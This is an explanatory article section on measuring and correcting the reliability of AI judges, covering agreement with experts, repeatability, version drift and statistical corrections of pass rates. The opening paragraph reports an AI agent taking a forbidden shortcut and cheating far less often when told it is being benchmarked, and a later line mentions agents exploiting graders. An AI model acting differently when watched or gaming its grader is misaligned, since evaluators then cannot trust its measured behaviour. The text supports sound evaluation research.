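Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behavior. In one of peralice's test environments, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt also stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment doesn't show whether training against graders caused the change, but an evaluator that used only the prompt with the benchmark statement would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without it by a factor of about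 five.

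## How is a judge's reliability measured, and how can its scores be corrected?

A judge that agents have learned to exploit can still look reliable if nobody compares its verdicts with better evidence, usually expert labels for a sample of the work. With enough labels, researchers can also estimate the judge's error rates and correct its scores. But the error rates can change with the model being evaluated and the version of the judge, and the corrections save fewer expert labels than researchers might hope.

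### Checking a judge against experts

A sound check has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the work that the judge will grade.
2. Have several experts label it independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Measure how far the experts agree with one another.
4. Compare the judge's verdicts with the experts' labels, and calculate sensitivity and specificity separately.
5. Run the judge several times on the same items.
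6. Repeat the comparison for each model whose work the judge will grade.

The sample often has to be large because only the faulty items are used to estimate specificity. The invented judge from the 100-item table caught 10 of 20 faulty items, so its estimated specificity is 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.30 to 0.70. Narrowing the interval to 0.10 on either side takes about 96 faulty items, which means labeling about 480 items if a fifth are faulty.

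Because that much labeling is expensive, researchers may have a model do some of it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) compares a judge with reference scores for 54 directories of code. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The agreement figures therefore mostly measure how well the judge agrees with another model, as the paper acknowledges.

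Researchers also need to keep the test sample separate from any examples they use to improve the judge. In the RAND study *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) used four expert-graded benchmarks, covering essays, biology and harmful requests, to compare five ways of instructing a judge. The simplest method, a single rubric, worked best, with an average error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than the baseline judges'. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than using it whole. Automatic prompt optimization also did poorly, often because it overfitted to the artificial examples used to tune it.

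In several cases, the single-rubric judge was at least as accurate as a small group of non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues still advise checking a judge against experts in the field before using it. Their judges included GPT-4.1, so newer models may handle complicated instructions better.

Past conference decisions are a readily available source of labels for testing a judge, but the judge may have seen them in training. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 papers with public decisions from ICLR 2026. It recognized 28, and all 27 first authors it named were correct. An older version, Opus 4.6, accepted all 11 papers with public decisions that it reported recognizing during review, compared with about five expected from its decisions on similar papers. Using papers whose decisions came after the judge's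 training avoids this problem.

### When experts disagree

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, including when some of them skip items or when they use a rating scale:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the 100-item table, the two raters disagree on 15% of items. Together they gave 165 passes and 35 fails, and two verdicts drawn at random from those 200 would differ about 29% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.29 ≈ 0.48, the same as kappa.

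In ReplicatorBench, a benchmark of social-science replications by Nguyen and colleagues, human agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.591, meaning that people disagreed about 41% as much as chance would predict. Krippendorff suggested a minimum of 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The benchmark's final verdicts have a firmer basis because each human team registered in advance what would count as a successful replication, such as a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Where such a test exists, using it is better than asking more people for their opinion.

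Experts' labeling mistakes can make a judge look less accurate than it is. Suppose that 20 of 100 items are faulty and the experts mislabel 5% of both the sound and the faulty items. They label four sound items as faulty and one faulty item as sound. A perfect judge would fail only 19 of the 23 items labeled faulty, so its specificity would appear to be 0.83 instead of 1.

How to handle a disagreement between experts depends on its cause. If the rubric item is ambiguous, the researchers should rewrite it and have people label it again. If one expert overlooked something, a third can decide the label. But if the experts want different things from a research report, a majority vote only hides the disagreement, and it is more informative to keep all the labels and report how well the judge agrees with each expert.

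Dropping the items that experts disagree on makes a judge look better than it will be in use. Hwang and colleagues compared their judge's scores with expert rankings of individual reports and found a rank correlation of 0.25 on all the data and 0.36 where the experts agreed.

Hwang and colleagues also collected figures on how other benchmarks of research reports validate their judges. These six asked people which of two or more reports they preferred:

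| Benchmark | Experts with one another | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearchGym (kappa) | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| DeepResearch-ReportEval | not reported | 61.1% |

The judges for ScholarQA-CS2 and OpenScholar have almost the same agreement with experts, but only the OpenScholar judge falls far short of the agreement between humans. The ScholarQA-CS2 judge does nearly as well as a second expert, but this is weak evidence of reliability because two people picking between two reports at random would agree about half the time. The 61.1% for DeepResearch-ReportEval is hard to interpret without a figure for agreement between humans.

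Asking people which report they prefer works best for ranking whole systems, because many individual disagreements average out. It doesn't show whether a particular measure works, since a judge could rank systems correctly overall and still be bad at checking citations. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend having experts label each quality separately. They also found that the results depended on how well the experts knew the question's subject.

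### Could the judge replace one of the experts?

Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025 to help measure a judge's reliability. At least three people label the same items. Researchers then leave out each person in turn and check, item by item, whether that person or the judge better matches the remaining people.

Suppose that, out of 100 items, the judge matches the other people better than the left-out person does on 12, the left-out person matches them better on 18, and the two tie on 70. If ties count for both, the judge does at least as well on 82 items and the person on 88. The test allows the judge a margin because it is cheaper than a person. The judge trails by 6 points here, but with only 100 items the true gap could plausibly be as large as 15, so it passes against this person with a margin of 20 points but not with a margin of 10. The judge passes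 overall if it passes against at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests.

The margin sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up for a lower price, so they should choose it before they see the results. The test also uses human experts as its standard, so a mediocre judge can pass if the experts barely agree with one another.

Guo's study of conference papers made a similar comparison using 99 submissions with three human reviews each. For each submission, it left out one reviewer and compared the other two reviewers' average rating with the left-out reviewer's rating and with Claude Opus 5.5's ranking. The correlation was 0.44 for Claude and 0.23 for the left-out reviewer, though the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. Claude could apparently rank these papers as well as one more reviewer could.

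### Running the judge again

Researchers at the University of Auckland, led by Zongrui Yang, tested repeatability in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* Several models each reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. According to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, the steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times to 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. Scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

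Voss considers this a failure of the most basic requirement for a reviewer. I think that's too harsh, because ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. If every paper had the same chance of getting its usual score, a chance of about 94.5% per run would produce 56.5% over ten runs. Human reviewing isn't very repeatable either. At the 2021 NeurIPS conference, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 submissions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

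*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) used a less demanding measure, how often an AI reviewer changed its rating between two independent reviews of the same version of a paper. Six AI reviewers rated 150 ICLR 2027 submissions. The decision model Jev and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were the most consistent, changing their ratings in 5% and 6% of cases when asked only for a rating. The other models, and Sonnet when it wrote a review first, changed theirs in 10% to 38% of cases.

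But the steady reviewers disagreed with each other. Jev rated 99% of the papers weak accept or higher, while Sonnet did so for 17%. The models also ranked the papers differently, with rank correlations between models of only 0.15 to 0.66.

Repeated runs are also useful as a control. Leysen and colleagues tested whether a statement about how the authors had used AI would affect a paper's rating. They changed only that statement and compared its effect with that of reviewing the unchanged paper again. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments lowered Sonnet's ratings by 0.19 points on a ten-point scale and Gemini 4 Argon's by 0.48.

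These seemingly small drops changed decisions when the researchers simulated a conference that accepts the best-rated 27.4% of papers. When they added the statement about the agent to one accepted paper at a time, Sonnet rejected 18 percentage points more of these papers than when it reviewed them again without the statement. Argon rejected 16 points more. Sonnet was one of the steadiest reviewers, but also one of the most affected by the statement, which changed nothing in the research.

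Some studies need fewer repeats. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which tests whether rewriting a paper changes its AI reviews, uses 504 papers but measures the usual variation in scores on only ten, with ten reviews from each model. The researchers can then tell whether a change in score is larger than that variation.

When a judge grades with a rubric, its final grade can be less repeatable than its verdicts on individual items. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, a submission passes only if every relevant rubric item passes, so a single changed verdict can change the result. The paper therefore measures agreement separately for rubric items, pass decisions and overall grades, using two judges that graded 52 submissions four times each.

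### When a new version replaces the judge

Developers often replace their models within months, and a judge's standards can change far more between versions than between runs. Guo had 20 models review ICLR 2027 submissions before the conference announced its decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers as weak accept or better, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, rated only 10% of them that highly. Ninety-five papers fell below weak accept and none rose to it. On 60 papers, the share rated weak accept or better fell similarly, from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. By contrast, rerunning the same version on 22 to 24 papers moved between one and five of them across that threshold.

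Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't fix this. Given this rate, Opus 4.6 rated 92% of a smaller sample as weak accept or better, and Opus 5.5 rated 12% that highly. The two versions agreed much more on how to rank the papers than on how many to accept. On 57 papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, but the shares they would have accepted differed by 44 points.

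The newer version isn't necessarily a worse reviewer. After GPT-6 Astra rewrote both versions' reviews in a neutral format, the Opus 5.5 reviews contained a median of 27 weaknesses, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model judged that the papers supported 83% of Opus 5.5's criticisms and 87% of Opus 4.6's. Opus 5.5 may find more faults and count them against the paper. But a conference that switched to Opus 5.5 and kept the old cutoff would reject many papers because the model had changed.

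One remedy is to let each version select its own top 30%. The two Opus versions then agreed on 46.5 of 56 papers on average, compared with 32 using their original ratings. This made the versions more consistent but not clearly more accurate, since agreement with the human ratings hardly changed. Guo therefore recommends fixing and reporting the version, and rechecking any cutoff against human decisions whenever the version changes. Guo has also registered tests against the final ICLR decisions, due on December 16, 2026.

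### Correcting a pass rate

A judge's rate of agreement with experts doesn't show how far off its scores are. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a model's pass rate by up to 15 points. If it overstates one model's rate and understates another's, it can rank them in the wrong order even when they differ by almost 30 points. For models that differ by a point or two, agreement would have to be above 99% to rule out a wrong ranking.

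A correction needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge passes some sound items and some faulty ones, so its observed pass rate is:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is called the Rogan-Gladen correction, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The judge in the 100-item table has a sensitivity of 0.9375 and a specificity of 0.50, and it passes 85% of the items. The corrected rate is (0.85 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.9375 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.4375 = 80%, which matches the experts' pass rate.

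Now suppose the same judge grades a second model that is closely related to it. Only 60% of this model's work is sound, but the judge shares some of the model's blind spots and catches only 30% of its faulty work. The model's observed pass rate is 0.60 × 0.9375 + 0.40 × 0.70 ≈ 84%.

| | First model | Related model |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 60% |
| Judge's specificity | 0.50 | 0.30 |
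| Observed pass rate | 85% | 84% |
| Corrected with the first model's error rates | 80% | 78% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 80% | 60% |

The models are 20 points apart, but the judge's raw scores differ by only one point. Applying the first model's correction to both widens the gap to just two points. The related model's corrected score of 78% is also more misleading than the raw 84%, because it appears to account for the judge's errors. Each model therefore needs its own labeled sample.

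Even the right correction can be unstable. Dividing by 0.4375 more than doubles any error in the observed rate, and the estimates of sensitivity and specificity also have errors. The confidence interval for the first model's specificity runs from 0.30 to 0.70, and across that range the corrected rate varies from 63% to 86%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, as they do for a judge that passes everything, the judge provides no information and the formula requires dividing by zero.

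The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labeled sample and on the new work. This can still hold if the share of faulty work changes, but it fails if the faults become harder to spot. The correction also assumes that the expert labels are right. If they aren't, it estimates how much work the experts would pass, which may differ from how much is sound.

### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

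Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two error rates. It measures how far the judge's pass rate is from the experts' on the labeled items and applies the difference to the unlabeled ones:

estimate = judge's pass rate on unlabeled items + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate on labeled items)

Suppose the judge grades another 1,000 items from the first model and passes 84%. On the 100 labeled items, the experts passed 80% and the judge passed 85%, so the estimated pass rate is 84 + (80 − 85) = 79%.

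This is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that the labeled items are a random sample from the same population as the others. If the experts labeled only easy items, or if the new items came from a different model, the estimate would no longer be reliable. A bad judge can also make the estimate noisier. For n labeled and N unlabeled items, the variance is:

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(judge − expert) / n

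In the example, the standard error is 4.0 points, the same as with the 100 expert labels alone. The 1,000 extra verdicts don't reduce it because the judge disagrees with the experts too often.

A refinement takes a weighted average of this estimate and the experts' own pass rate, with the weights chosen to minimize the variance. Here the weights are about equal, which gives 79.5% with a standard error of 3.5 points. About 128 expert labels alone would give the same precision, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts add as much precision as about 28 more expert labels.

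Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a method for cases with very few labels. It looks for the combination of failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that makes the observed verdicts most likely. The quantity it maximizes has two parts:

log-likelihood = sum over labeled items of log P(expert's verdict, judge's verdict) + sum over unlabeled items of log P(judge's verdict)

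For example, the probability that both the expert and the judge fail an item is the failure rate times the specificity. Earlier researchers had used this approach without limiting the judge's error rates. With few labels, however, the best fit can include an implausible sensitivity or specificity. Shen and colleagues therefore confine each rate to a range estimated from the labeled items, which they call a 75% credible interval. For a judge that caught 10 of 20 faulty items, specificity would have to be between about 0.38 and 0.62. The range narrows as the number of labels grows.

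These limits reduce noise but can introduce bias, since a 75% interval will miss the true value about a quarter of the time. In tests, the average squared error was still up to about 9% lower than with other methods. A version that estimates the rates separately for the judge's more and less confident verdicts did up to about 30% better than the strongest alternative. The gains were largest with few labels.

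The basic version assumes that the judge is equally reliable on all kinds of item, and both versions assume that the items are independent and come from one model. Neither version can correct for a labeled sample that doesn't represent the unlabeled items.

### How many labels a judge can save

The best possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues show that this holds for any method that gives the right answer on average, however many verdicts the judge provides:

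labels needed with the judge / labels needed without it = 1 − ρ²

For the judge in the 100-item table, ρ is 0.49 and ρ² is 0.24, so even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, researchers would need 76 expert labels to match the precision of 100 expert labels alone.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that, if the judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge also grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. In the most favorable case, the judge marks all ten wrong answers as wrong, along with ten correct ones. ρ² is then 0.44, so researchers would still need 56 labels for every 100 they would need without the judge. As the two accuracies rise together, the best possible saving approaches half.

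This is a serious limitation for testing the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. In experiments on a multiple-choice benchmark and a collection of chatbot answers, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Those models are now old, but the mathematical result depends only on how the judge compares with the model it assesses.

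The proof assumes pass-or-fail scores and a random choice of items to label, though a slightly weaker version covers judges that return a number between 0 and 1. Labeling the items where the judge is least certain, instead of a random sample, might save more labels. The proof also applies only to unbiased methods, so it doesn't strictly cover the method by Shen and colleagues, which accepts some bias in return for less noise. Finally, the bound applies to estimating a pass rate, not to finding individual faults. A judge that catches every fault but is wrong in half of its objections saves fewer than half of the labels needed to estimate the pass rate, but in the example above it would let a person find all ten wrong answers by checking 20 items instead of 100.
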